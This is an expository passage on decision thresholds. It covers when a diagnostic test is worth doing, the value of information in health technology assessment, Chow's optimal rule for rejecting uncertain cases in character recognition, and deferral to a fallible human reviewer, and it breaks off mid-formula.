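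The same test can be useful for a man whose pain is less predictably linked to exertion. About two-thirds of such men have coronary artery disease. An abnormal result raises the probability to about 90 percent, and a normal one lowers it to about 41 percent. If a physician's treatment threshold were, for illustration, 50 percent, a free exercise test would be useful for probabilities between 18 and 74 percent. That range includes the man with atypical pain, but the man with typical angina is well outside it.

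The conclusion also depends on which treatment the physician is considering. Surgery has a different balance of benefit and harm from medical treatment, so its threshold is different. A test result that cannot affect whether the man takes tablets might still affect whether he has an operation.

### Separating the cost of a test from its errors

A test's errors and its cost each put bounds on testing, even without the other. UCSF separates the two effects using a bedside test for influenza. An antiviral drug costs $60 and shortens the illness by about a day, which UCSF values at $160. Treating a patient with influenza therefore has a net benefit of $100, and treating one without it does $60 of harm, so the treatment threshold is 37.5 percent. The test costs $10 and has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95.

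| Test | Testing threshold | Test-treatment threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect but free | 4% | 70% |
| Perfect but costs $10 | 10% | 83% |
| Imperfect and costs $10 | 17% | 57% |

For a perfect test, the formulas reduce to *h*/B and 1 − *h*/H. At the lower threshold, a 10 percent chance of influenza, a physician tests ten patients to find one case, so she spends $100 on tests and gains $100 from treating that patient. At the upper threshold, where one patient in six does not have influenza, she spends $60 on six tests to save one $60 course of the drug. The burden of a scan in a decision curve is the same ratio as the lower threshold, *h*/B.

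UCSF suggests two questions to find out why a test is not worth doing. The first is whether the physician would order the test if it were perfect. If she would not, the obstacle is its pain, risk or expense. Doctors do not perform lumbar punctures on feverish infants who look well, because the chance of finding anything is too low to justify these burdens. The second question is whether she would order the test if it were painless, safe and free. If she still would not, the obstacle is its errors. This is one reason doctors do not screen 30-year-old women with mammography, since false alarms would vastly outnumber the cancers.

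Testing can still be the wrong choice when the answer to both questions is yes. A patient with a 15 percent chance of influenza is inside the zone for the free test and the perfect one, but outside it for the real test, which is neither free nor perfect. Testing her would lose $1.30 on average compared with sending her home.

### How reliable the bounds are

The arithmetic has been easy since at least 1986, when Eraker, Eeckhoudt and Vanbutsele presented a microcomputer program that let physicians apply the method with graphics. The inputs are harder to determine, so UCSF offers the formulas for understanding the decision rather than for use at the bedside.

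*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* puts the testing threshold for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, at 2.0 percent. Patients below it might avoid a formal evaluation of their chest pain. In published studies the paper cites, 0.5 to 3.1 percent of patients had the syndrome within 30 days of a negative evaluation. A patient just below the threshold who goes home untested therefore runs about the same risk as many patients whose evaluation was negative.

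Estimates of a test's accuracy can be as uncertain as the utilities. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* lists 13 studies of CT scans for detecting whether lung cancer has spread to the middle of the chest, with estimates of sensitivity ranging from 0.29 to 0.95. In one study the scan has a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.98, so its Youden index is 0.72 and it could have a wide middle zone. In another the sensitivity is 0.29 and the specificity is 0.46, so the index is −0.25 and no patient should have the scan for this purpose, even if it were free. Sensitivity may also vary with the prior, since early disease produces fewer signs and is harder to detect. A physician who uses an average sensitivity will then set the testing threshold too low, because the test performs worst in patients near that threshold.

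A different error, using the same cut-off whatever the prior, makes the zone too narrow. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the cut-off is the value chosen to separate positive from negative. In the exercise test, a cut-off of 2.5 millimetres for the change in the electrical trace gives very few false positives but misses many patients with the disease, while a cut-off of 1 millimetre finds many more of them but gives far more false positives. The best cut-off depends on the prior. Loosening it is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point in the false-positive rate adds at least (1 − *p*)/*p* × H/B points of sensitivity. For the sore throat, this minimum is 5.4 points when the probability of infection is 2 percent, but only 0.11 when it is 50 percent.

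Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard derivation ignores this choice. It uses one fixed pair of values for sensitivity and specificity, and so sets the testing threshold too high, the test-treatment threshold too low, or both. Suppose the swab gives a numerical reading, and its sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 belong to an intermediate cut-off. A strict cut-off might have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99, and a lenient one a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.6. Using the strict cut-off for unlikely cases lowers the testing threshold from 1.8 to 1.1 percent. Using the lenient one for likely cases raises the test-treatment threshold from 47 to 80 percent. A physician who relied on the single published cut-off would prescribe the antibiotic without a swab to a patient with a 60 percent chance of infection, even though a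 very low reading could have shown that the patient did not need it.

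## The value of information from a further test

With the testing and test-treatment thresholds, a physician can decide whether to order a test, but not how much the result is worth. Patients with a 2 percent and a 10 percent chance of streptococcal infection both fall in the middle zone, yet the swab is worth about eleven times as much for the second as for the first. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, defined the two quantities needed for such comparisons:

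expected value of perfect information = expected utility of acting after learning the true state − expected utility of the best action now

expected value of sample information = expected utility of acting after seeing the test result − expected utility of the best action now

Subtracting the cost of the test from the second quantity gives what they call the expected net gain of sampling.

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard explained the value of perfect information by imagining a clairvoyant who could tell a construction company the lowest rival bid for a contract. The most the company should pay for this information is its expected profit with it minus its expected profit without it.

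Both definitions average over the answers the decision-maker might receive. Suppose a physician would send a patient with a 5 percent chance of infection home without an antibiotic. Learning that the patient is infected would be worth 9 units, because the physician would then prescribe one. Learning that she is not infected would be worth nothing, so the average is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 units.

Subtracting the cost of a test makes sense only if that cost and the consequences of treatment are in the same units and can be added together. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that this is often possible in units other than money. A clinic director considering a new drug can count the patients cured, both during a trial and afterwards. If the drug has unpleasant side effects, he can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be before he adopted it. If his answer is 5 percentage points, he would count a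 cure rate of 70 percent as 65 percent, or 650 cures per 1,000 patients.

### Two states and two actions

For the sore throat, the value of perfect information follows from what each action can lose. Sending the patient home loses B if she is infected, an expected loss of *p* × B. Treating her loses H if she is not, an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × H. The physician chooses the action with the smaller expected loss, and learning the true state would remove that loss entirely. So

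expected value of perfect information = the smaller of *p* × B and (1 − *p*) × H

The first term rises with *p* and the second falls. They are equal at the treatment threshold, so the value of perfect information is highest there, at BH/(B + H), or 0.9 units in this example.

No real test can be worth more than perfect information, so a physician can rule out some tests without knowing how accurate they are. At a 2 percent chance of infection, perfect information is worth 0.18 units, so a test that costs more than that is not worth doing.

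The testing formulas, without the test cost, give the value of an imperfect test. This is the test's advantage over sending everyone home if the probability of disease is below the treatment threshold, or over treating everyone if it is above. If that advantage is negative, the value is zero, because the physician can ignore the result. The values for the swab are as follows.

| Chance of infection | Best action without a test | Perfect information | Swab | Swab minus its cost |
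|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Send home | 0.09 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5% | Send home | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 10% | Either | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 30% | Treat | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 50% | Treat | 0.50 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the probability of infection is 1 percent before the test, a positive swab raises it to only 8.3 percent. This is still below the treatment threshold, so the patient goes home without treatment whatever the result.

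As the prior increases, the value of the swab rises up to the treatment threshold and then falls. It equals the test cost of 0.05 at the testing threshold (1.8 percent) and the test-treatment threshold (47 percent). The middle zone is therefore the set of priors at which the test is worth more than it costs.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show the same result with a graph of the expected utility of the physician's best action against the probability of infection. The line is flat at zero up to 10 percent, then rises steeply. A patient at 10 percent has an 18 percent chance of a positive swab, which would raise her probability of infection to 50 percent, where treatment is worth 4 units. Otherwise her probability falls to 1.2 percent and she goes home. The average is 0.18 × 4 = 0.72 units, compared with zero without the swab. The gain comes from the bend in the line, because if both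 results left her on the same straight stretch, the average would equal the value she started with and the swab would be worth nothing.

### Why uncertainty alone does not justify a test

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a question with two equally likely answers. A physician is most uncertain about a patient with a 50 percent chance of infection, and the swab removes 0.53 bits of that uncertainty on average. At a 10 percent chance, it removes only 0.21 bits. Yet the swab is worth 0.72 units to the patient at 10 percent and nothing to the patient at 50 percent, because a negative result would lower the latter's probability only to 10 percent, where treating is still as good as not treating.

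The number of bits depends on the prior and the accuracy of the test, but not on B and H. If a missed infection were no worse than a needless antibiotic, the treatment threshold would be 50 percent, and the swab would be worth most where it removes the most uncertainty. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises that testing is likely to help most at intermediate probabilities, and also that it is likely to help near the treatment threshold. These agree only if the threshold is intermediate. A safe and effective treatment has a low threshold, so the second piece of advice is the one to follow in that case.

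The chapter's example of a patient with chronic pancreatitis, a painful inflammation of the pancreas, shows how a large uncertainty can matter less than a small one. The man has 20 years to live, which he considers equivalent to 12 healthy years if the pain continues. An operation kills 5 percent of patients and relieves the pain of about 60 percent of the survivors. It therefore offers him 0.95 × (0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12) = 15.96 healthy years on average. (The chapter's own total, 16.8, leaves out the deaths.)

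Knowing in advance whether he would survive the operation is worth more than twice as much as knowing whether it would relieve his pain, even though he is much less certain about the pain. There is a 40 percent chance he would learn that the pain would continue. He would then refuse the operation and avoid a 5 percent risk of losing 12 healthy years, a gain of 0.6, so knowing about the pain is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 healthy years. Knowing whether he would survive is worth 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 healthy years.

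### Claxton's argument against significance tests

Agencies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) face a similar choice for whole populations when they advise on whether the health service should pay for a new treatment. The evidence for this work, called health technology assessment, often consists of a few trials. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, proposed that an agency should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit and decide separately whether more research is worth paying for. The treatment would not have to pass the conventional test of statistical significance, which requires a difference that chance would rarely produce if the treatments were equally good.

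Suppose a trial estimates that a new treatment is better by 1 unit per patient, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) of 1 unit. The difference is not statistically significant, but if an agency has no other evidence and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is an 84 percent chance that the new treatment is better. If the agency waits for significance, patients lose 1 unit each on average while it waits.

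Perfect information about which treatment is better would be worth 0.083 units per patient. The agency can find the most that research could be worth by multiplying this by the number of patients who would benefit. *Cost-effectiveness of a cardiac output-guided haemodynamic therapy algorithm in high-risk patients* makes this calculation for the British health service, for a method of managing patients' circulation around major abdominal surgery. It takes the number of eligible patients from hospital records, assumes that research would benefit patients for five years and discounts future benefits by 3.5 percent a year. On the same assumptions, 10,000 patients a year count as about 46,700 patients today, so perfect information about the new treatment would be worth about 3,900 units. A trial that cost more than this would not be worth running, even though the treatment is worth adopting.

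If the estimate were 2 units with the same standard error, the difference would be significant, but perfect information would still be worth about 400 units, so a cheap study might be worthwhile. The agency therefore cannot answer either of its questions with a significance test.

The usual 5 percent test amounts roughly to adopting a treatment only if the chance that it is better exceeds 97.5 percent. As a treatment threshold, this would imply that a mistaken adoption is 39 times as bad as a mistaken rejection. That ratio might suit a dangerous drug, but the convention applies it to every drug. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that statisticians treated .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe".

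A later paper, titled *Decision curve analysis* like Vickers and Elkin's, makes the same argument about prediction models. Waiting for a statistically significant improvement in net benefit could require samples in the millions, and patients would go without useful models in the meantime. The paper compares the decision to choosing between two bus routes. A statistician should take the route that looks faster on the data she has, and can record more journey times for the next trip.

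Further research can also be worthwhile on an option that should not be used for now. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* considers whether redesigned information sheets help trials keep their participants. The two available studies suggest that trials would lose about 20 more participants per 1,000 with the redesigned sheets than with standard ones, so organisers should keep the standard sheets for now. But there is a 33 percent chance that the redesigned sheets help, and the guidance values further research on them at about 11 participants per 1,000. The median for all the retention strategies it covers is about 4, so the redesigned sheets are a better subject for research than most alternatives.

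### When adoption is hard to reverse

Claxton's rule works best when an agency can adopt a treatment, continue to study it and drop it if the results are bad. The main objection is that adoption can be hard to undo or prevent the research that would show whether it was a mistake.

Suppose a new device would treat 1,000 patients a year for five years. It has a 70 percent chance of gaining 1 unit per patient and a 30 percent chance of losing 1 unit, so the expected gain is 0.4 units per patient. A one-year study would settle whether the device produces the gain or the loss. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the study, the expected totals are as follows.

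| | Approve without a study | Approve during the study | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equipment to buy | 2,000 | 3,200 | 2,800 |
| Equipment costing 1,500 units | 500 | 1,700 | 1,750 |

If there is no equipment to buy, the agency should approve the device and study it at the same time. If approval would prevent the study, the agency should wait, because the results would improve the outcome by 1,200 units over the last four years, while waiting loses 400 units in the first year. The difference of 800 units is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice that immediate approval would remove.

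The equipment makes waiting the better choice even if the study can go ahead after approval. Waiting lets the agency see the study's result before it spends the 1,500 units, so it buys the equipment only if the device works. This is better than approving at once whenever the equipment costs more than about 1,330 units. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* makes the general point that new data are worth less after approval than before it if reversing the approval has a cost.

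Standard appraisals can hide this problem. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, explain that analysts usually spread the price of equipment over all the patients it will treat during its lifetime. In the example, each of 5,000 patients is allocated 0.3 units, which leaves an expected gain of 0.1 per patient, so the device looks worth buying. But if the agency withdraws it after a year, the health service can't recover the share allocated to the 4,000 patients not yet treated.

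Equipment is one obstacle to reversing a decision. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* adds the time and effort of changing clinical guidelines and switching patients to another treatment. Approval can also block research. Claxton and colleagues note that once everyone can have the treatment, a randomised trial may become unethical or struggle to recruit, and the manufacturer has little incentive to pay for one.

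The expected benefit that patients lose while waiting for a good treatment can outweigh the option value of delay. Some patients, however, may still receive the treatment during the delay. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a design that therefore counts outcomes for patients outside the trial, given the treatments they currently receive, and continues the trial only while more data are worth their cost.

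### How health technology assessment uses the method

Health economists measure the cost of a treatment partly by the health that the same money would have produced elsewhere. A treatment is cost-effective if it produces more health than it displaces. *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research* works through an example appraisal of a health programme in these terms. It measures health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or death.

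The programme would avert an expected 1,868 DALYs, compared with 1,500 if the money were spent elsewhere. With an expected net gain of 368 DALYs, the health service should introduce the programme on current evidence. But its effect is uncertain, and if the measured outcome is below 0.07, the programme does more harm than good. Research that revealed this would let the health service avoid the loss. Averaged over all possible findings, the research is worth 59 DALYs, and a funder should pay at most $17,800 for it. The paper suggests that such research may be a low priority if it would inform only this decision. The findings would be worth more if they also applied to other countries' decisions.

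Claxton and colleagues' algorithm extends this reasoning to cases where approval affects research. An agency can approve a treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues ("approval with research"), or pay for it only for patients in a suitable study ("only in research"). If the treatment has no large irrecoverable costs, the choice is as follows.

| Is more research worth its cost? | Cost-effective on current evidence | Not cost-effective on current evidence |
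|---|---|---|
| No | Approve | Reject |
| Yes, with or without approval | Approval with research | Only in research |
| Yes, but approval would prevent it | Only in research, unless early access is worth more | Only in research |
| Yes, but only after approval | Approval with research | Approval with research if the findings are worth more than the interim losses, otherwise reject |

The last row covers questions such as rare side effects, which may appear only when many people use a treatment. Large irrecoverable costs can shift a cost-effective treatment from approval with research to only in research, as in the equipment example. McKenna, Soares and colleagues conclude in *Unifying Research and Reimbursement Decisions* that a treatment must be cost-effective to be approved, but that a cost-effective treatment may still be rejected and one that is not cost-effective need not be.

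The extra options also affect what an agency should pay. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, show that the highest price that justifies outright approval, rather than use only in research, is always below the price at which a treatment is just cost-effective. If the gains and losses from the device exclude its price, an agency that could only approve or reject it would pay up to 0.4 units per patient. But if approval would prevent the study and the agency could wait, it should wait even if the device were free. The 2011 paper makes the same point about treatments that may be harmful or whose benefits are very uncertain.

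It is less clear how far agencies have adopted these methods. *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, an impact statement for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, cites two pilot studies and NICE's funding of a Decision Support Unit as evidence of the influence of the York economists who developed many of the methods. These examples suggest interest in the methods, but they don't show that the calculations changed particular decisions.

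Approval with research also depends on somebody doing the research. The 2011 paper reports that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do it, since threatening to withdraw a treatment merely because the promised study had not taken place was neither ethical nor believable. If the research is not done, an agency that approved the device in the example would expect 2,000 units rather than 3,200, and would have done better to wait.

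## Chow's rule for rejecting uncertain cases

A health agency can weigh each treatment separately before deciding whether to wait for more evidence, but the designer of a reading machine needs a rule in advance that covers every mark the machine might scan. Chow derived the best such rule in 1957 and worked out its consequences in 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

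### The character reader of 1957

Chow's machine read numerals and a few symbols printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A permanent magnet first magnetised the ink, and a read head then turned the shape of each passing character into a varying electrical signal. An amplifier and a delay line converted the signal into a row of voltages. Worn printing and electrical noise changed the voltages, so a badly printed 4 could produce nearly the same row as a 9.

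Chow's design calculated how probable the voltages were for each character and weighted the result by how often that character occurred. It then chose the option with the smallest expected loss, which could be any of the labels or a rejection. A simpler design would choose the character whose ideal signal best matched the voltages, and reject if the second-best match scored more than a fixed fraction of the best score. Chow pointed out that this simpler design was not optimal for either of the two kinds of noise he analysed.

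Chow required only that misreading a character cause a greater loss than rejecting it, and that rejecting it cause a greater loss than reading it correctly. Highleyman later used the same ordering of losses and credited Chow with the general solution. The losses could be in dollars or units of utility, and could differ between mistakes. For example, recording a 4 as an asterisk might be less serious than recording it as a 9. Chow expected misreadings to cause far greater losses than rejections, because the main worry was undetected errors.

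### The rule and its proof

The 1970 paper uses a simpler set of costs, with one value for any error, one for any rejection and one for any correct reading. Chow's rule is then to reject a case when the highest posterior probability is below 1 − *t*, and otherwise to choose the most probable label. The rejection threshold *t* is a ratio of costs:

*t* = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

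If a correct reading costs 1 cent, a rejection 3 cents and an error 11 cents, *t* is 2/10, or 0.2. The machine should therefore reject any character whose most probable label has a probability below 80 percent. (The symbol varies between papers: Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write *t* for Chow's 1 − *t*.)

The proof for two classes is short. Let a correct reading cost 0, an error 1 and a rejection *c*, so that *t* = *c*. If *p* is the probability that a blurred mark is a Q rather than an O, the expected costs are

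label it Q: 1 − *p*

label it O: *p*

reject it: *c*

The machine's overall expected cost is the average over all the marks it scans, so it is lowest when the machine takes the cheapest option for each mark. Rejecting is cheapest when *c* is below both *p* and 1 − *p*, which means that

*c* < *p* < 1 − *c*

In this range the more probable letter has a probability below 1 − *c*, which is Chow's condition. Outside it, choosing the more probable letter gives the lowest expected loss. At either boundary, rejecting gives the same expected loss as choosing that letter.

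With two classes, the range exists only if *c* is less than one half. Even when a mark is equally likely to be a Q or an O, a guess is right half the time, so guessing is better than rejecting if a rejection is more than half as bad as an error. The limit rises with the number of classes and is 1 − 1/*n* for *n* classes. A guess among ten equally likely digits is wrong nine times in ten, so rejecting can be worthwhile at any *c* below 0.9.

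Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the rule can be applied without knowing the exact value of *p*. With *c* = 0.2, the machine only has to determine whether *p* is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. Whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. They therefore train one classifier for each of the two cut-offs instead of estimating *p*.

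### The tradeoff between errors and rejections

The owner of a machine may not know how much an error costs, but may know how many characters the clerks can check each day. Chow's rule is also best for this owner, because no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

This follows from the proof above. Let *E* be the share of all cases that the machine gets wrong and *R* the share it rejects. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of *t*, the expected loss per case is *E* + *tR*, which Chow's rule with threshold *t* minimizes. A rule with the same *R* and a smaller *E* would have a lower expected loss, so no such rule exists.

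Chow illustrated the tradeoff with two normal distributions. Suppose the machine takes one measurement of each mark. The measurements average +1 for Qs and −1 for Os, with a standard deviation of 1 for each letter. If the letters are equally common, a measurement *x* gives odds of e²ˣ in favour of Q. The machine should reject any mark whose measurement is closer to zero than ½ ln((1 − *t*)/*t*), which is 0.42 for *t* = 0.3 and 1.10 for *t* = 0.1. The results are as follows.

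| Threshold *t* | Rejected | Errors, of all marks | Errors, of accepted marks | Errors removed per 100 further rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% | |
| 0.4 | 10% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 45 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 7.7% | 9.7% | 35 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 4.5% | 6.8% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 15 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the machine rejects 205 of 1,000 marks, which halves the error rate. It would have misread 81 of these and read the other 124 correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 sends another 316 marks to the clerks but removes only 59 more errors.

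The last column falls because the threshold also determines how many errors each additional rejection removes. At a threshold of 0.3, each mark that the machine only just accepts has a 30 percent chance of being misread. Rejecting 100 such marks therefore removes about 30 errors, along with about 70 correct readings. With two classes, the rate cannot exceed one error removed for every two rejections.

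Chow turned this into a general relation. Each accepted case contributes its own chance of error, and the accepted cases are those for which this chance is at most *t*. Adding up the contributions gives

*E*(*t*) = −∫₀ᵗ *s* d*R*(*s*) = ∫₀ᵗ *R*(*s*) d*s* − *t* × *R*(*t*)

Dalitz (2009) also gives the second form in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*. The integral is the area under the rejection curve, which plots the share of cases rejected against the threshold. With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, the machine rejects nothing, so the area under the whole curve equals the error rate without rejection, which is 15.9 percent in the example.

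The area up to *t* also equals *E* + *tR*, the expected loss per case when each rejection counts as a loss of *t*. If that loss is 0.3, the best threshold in the example gives an expected loss of 0.139, compared with 0.159 for a machine that never rejects. A more cautious owner might choose a threshold of 0.1, but the machine would then reject so many cases that the expected loss would be 0.018 + 0.3 × 0.521 = 0.174, which is worse than never rejecting.

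Hellman and Raviv show that the rejection rate is at most the error rate without rejection divided by *t*. This limit holds because the machine would have misread each rejected case with a probability of at least *t*. A machine that misreads 1 percent of characters when it must label them all will reject at most 10 percent at a threshold of 0.1. The limit is of little use for less accurate machines. In the example, it is 53 percent at a threshold of 0.3, while the actual rejection rate is 20 percent.

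The tradeoff can also be abrupt. In Chow's other example, the two classes have uniform distributions that overlap, and every case in the overlap has the same one-third chance of error. With a threshold above one third, the rule accepts every case and has an error rate of 12.5 percent. With a threshold below one third, it rejects the whole overlap, 37.5 percent of cases, and makes no errors. It can reach an error rate between 0 and 12.5 percent only by rejecting some of the overlapping cases at random.

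### Estimating errors without checking them

The integral relation gives the error rate from rejection rates alone, so an engineer can estimate it without knowing the right answers. She runs the machine on unlabelled characters, records the share it would reject at each threshold, and calculates the error rate from the resulting curve.

Estimating the error rate from unlabelled cases can be more precise than counting mistakes. Fukunaga and Kessell compared the two methods in a 1972 paper, assuming a machine that has the correct probabilities. With two classes and an error rate of 15.9 percent, their formula implies that the estimate from unlabelled cases has at most 41 percent of the variance of a count. The variance is lower because a count records each case only as right or wrong, while the probabilities distinguish near-certain readings from guesses.

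The method's weakness is that it assumes the machine's probabilities are correct. When Fukunaga and Kessell simulated machines that estimated the distributions from examples, the calculated error rate was far below the true one. They suggested using the rejection curve to check the model instead. If a machine rejects many more or fewer cases than its model predicts, the model is probably wrong. Chow's rule depends on the same probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections.

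### When one error is worse than the other

A single threshold suits the Q and the O, where the two mistakes are about equally bad. For a sore throat, a missed infection costs 9 units and a needless antibiotic costs 1. Suppose a physician can pass the patient to a colleague who always makes the right decision, at a cost *c*. The expected costs are now

treat: (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

withhold: *p* × C(miss)

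pass on: *c*

Passing the patient on is cheapest when

*c* / C(miss) < *p* < 1 − *c* / C(false alarm)

and this range exists only if

*c* < C(miss) × C(false alarm) / [C(miss) + C(false alarm)]

In *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, Hu (2011) gives the same thresholds and condition, and credits the condition to Pietraszek. The limit on *c* is one half if both errors cost 1, as before, and 0.9 in the sore throat example. With *c* = 0.05, the physician should abstain on any patient whose chance of infection is between 0.6 and 95 percent, the same range as for a perfect test at that cost.

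Hu also allows the cost of rejecting to depend on the true class. Suppose abstaining on a patient without the infection still costs 0.05, but abstaining on an infected patient costs 0.5 because it delays her treatment. The lower threshold hardly moves, since few patients near it are infected. The upper threshold falls from 95 to 66 percent, because most patients near it are infected and would be harmed by waiting for a second opinion.

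If rejecting has the same cost for both classes and correct decisions have no cost, the two thresholds determine the ratio of the error costs. For example, a physician who abstains when the probability of disease is between 2 and 90 percent treats a miss as 0.10/0.02 = 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Hu's full version has six costs, one for each combination of two true classes and three decisions, but these determine only two thresholds. Many different sets of costs therefore lead to the same decisions, so we can infer less about people's values from their thresholds.

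Designers who don't know the error costs can limit the rejection rate instead, but with only an overall limit, a classifier may reject one class much more often than the other. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* tests this on abalone data in which only 8 percent of cases are positive. An earlier method, with an overall limit of 30 percent and equal error costs, rejected 73 percent of the positive cases and 27 percent of the negative ones, and its sensitivity was 0.26. The paper's own method sets a separate limit for each class. With both limits at 30 percent, it rejected 28 percent of the positives and 29 percent of the negatives, and its sensitivity was 0.83.

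Much of this difference came from the assumption of equal costs. When the earlier method counted a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, its sensitivity rose to 0.73, although it still rejected 42 percent of the positives. Separate limits are useful when a designer knows how many cases of each kind reviewers can handle. But setting them still implies a judgement about costs, because some set of costs would justify the two thresholds that result.

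### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow's rule rejects ambiguous marks but can't detect unfamiliar ones, such as a coffee stain. In the example with normal distributions, suppose the stain gives a measurement of 10. This is nine standard deviations above the average for a Q, so almost no real Q would produce it, but it is eleven above the average for an O, so an O is even less likely to. The odds in favour of Q are e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to 1, so the machine accepts the stain as a Q at any practical threshold.

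This happens because the posterior probabilities must add up to one, which, as Dalitz explains, leaves no room for an unknown class. Adding an "unknown" class doesn't solve the problem, because the training data contain no examples from which to estimate its distribution. Chow assumed that the designer knew every class and its probabilities, so ambiguity was the only reason to reject. This assumption was reasonable for a cheque with a fixed set of printed symbols. It is less reasonable for Chinese characters, some of which are so rare that a training set will probably miss them, or for a machine that sometimes cuts one character into two fragments.

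Dalitz credits Dubuisson and Masson with separating the two cases in 1993. They called Chow's kind of rejection an ambiguity reject and added a distance reject for cases that are far from all the training examples. They measured this distance as the average distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. In the normal example, a simple version would reject any measurement above 4 or below −4, which is more than three standard deviations from the nearer average. This would reject the coffee stain and only about 1 in 740 genuine letters.

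The two kinds of rejection also call for different responses. When a mark is ambiguous, the machine can narrow the clerk's choice by returning the set of labels that remain plausible, such as "Q or O", as in a scheme by Ha that Hu describes. Such a list would mislead the clerk if the mark were unfamiliar, because the right answer wouldn't be on it.

The distance threshold has a weaker basis than Chow's. The designer can calculate how many genuine letters it will reject, but not how many strange marks, because that depends on how often they occur and what they look like. A stain that measures 1.2 would still pass as a Q. Dalitz tried a method for detecting such cases on two historical prints. It worked well for broken or touching characters but was less reliable for specks and other noise.

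## The reject option as a test, and deferral to a fallible reviewer

A clerk who reads a rejected character and a throat swab for a doubtful sore throat both resolve uncertain cases, and the same formulas apply to both if neither makes errors. With a sensitivity and specificity of 1, the two testing thresholds reduce to *h*/B and 1 − *h*/H.

Hu gives the same bounds for Chow's rule with unequal error losses, where B is the loss from a miss, H the loss from a false alarm and *h* the loss from rejecting. The condition for a middle zone, *h* < BH/(B + H), is also the same in both theories. Rejection in Chow's theory is therefore equivalent to a perfect test with a fixed loss *h*.

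For the sore throat, the middle zone runs from 0.56 to 95 percent with a perfect test, but from 1.8 to 47 percent with the swab, which is right nine times in ten. A physician who uses the bounds for a perfect test, but refers patients to a colleague no more accurate than the swab, will refer far too many. Take 1,000 patients with a 70 percent chance of infection. Treating them all loses 300 units, one for each needless prescription. Referring them all loses 710 units, made up of 630 for the 70 infections the colleague misses, 30 for the 30 needless prescriptions, and 50 for the referrals themselves.

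### Including the reviewer's errors in the cost of rejecting

Chow's approach can also reproduce the bounds for an imperfect test. Hu's general rule lets the cost of rejecting depend on the true class, so that cost can include the reviewer's mistakes:

cost of rejecting a case with the disease = *h* + (1 − Se) × B

cost of rejecting a case without it = *h* + (1 − Sp) × H

For the swab these are 0.95 and 0.15 units, so Hu's rule gives bounds of 1.8 and 47 percent, the same as the testing formulas give.

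A single fixed referral cost is correct only if the expected cost of referral is the same for infected and uninfected patients. Suppose a colleague has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.91. Her mistakes add an expected loss of 0.09 units whether or not the patient is infected, so each referral costs 0.14 in total. Chow's bounds are then 0.14/9 and 1 − 0.14, or 1.6 and 86 percent, and the testing formulas give the same bounds. An engineer can therefore use Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer if the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

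### What each theory leaves out

Chow's cost of rejecting a case has to cover everything that happens to it afterwards, but his theory does not describe what happens. This omission matters little for a smudged cheque that a clerk can read in seconds, but it matters more in a hospital, where somebody still has to decide whether to treat the patient and may decide wrongly.

Pauker and Kassirer do describe what follows, but only for a single test whose accuracy is known and is the same for every patient. In their model, the physician acts as soon as she has the result. She can't order a second test, wait to see whether the symptoms change, or ask a colleague who is better with some patients than with others.

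Treating a referral as a test also obscures who makes the final decision. After a swab, the physician combines the result with what she already knew. If a patient had a 70 percent chance of infection, a negative swab lowers it to 21 percent. That is still above the treatment threshold, so she prescribes the antibiotic anyway and has wasted only the 0.05 units for the swab. If she instead hands the patient over to a colleague who is as accurate as the swab and whose decision is final, the average loss from doing so is 0.41 units. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which concerns language models in medicine, accordingly separates asking for more information about the patient from transferring the case to a clinician.

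### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed cost of rejection with the loss from the reviewer's actual decisions. Their model either labels a case or passes it to a decision-maker, who may have extra information but may also be biased or inconsistent. They called the approach learning to defer, and its aim is to minimise the loss of the model and the reviewer together. The best rule is to defer when

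reviewer's expected loss + cost of asking < model's expected loss

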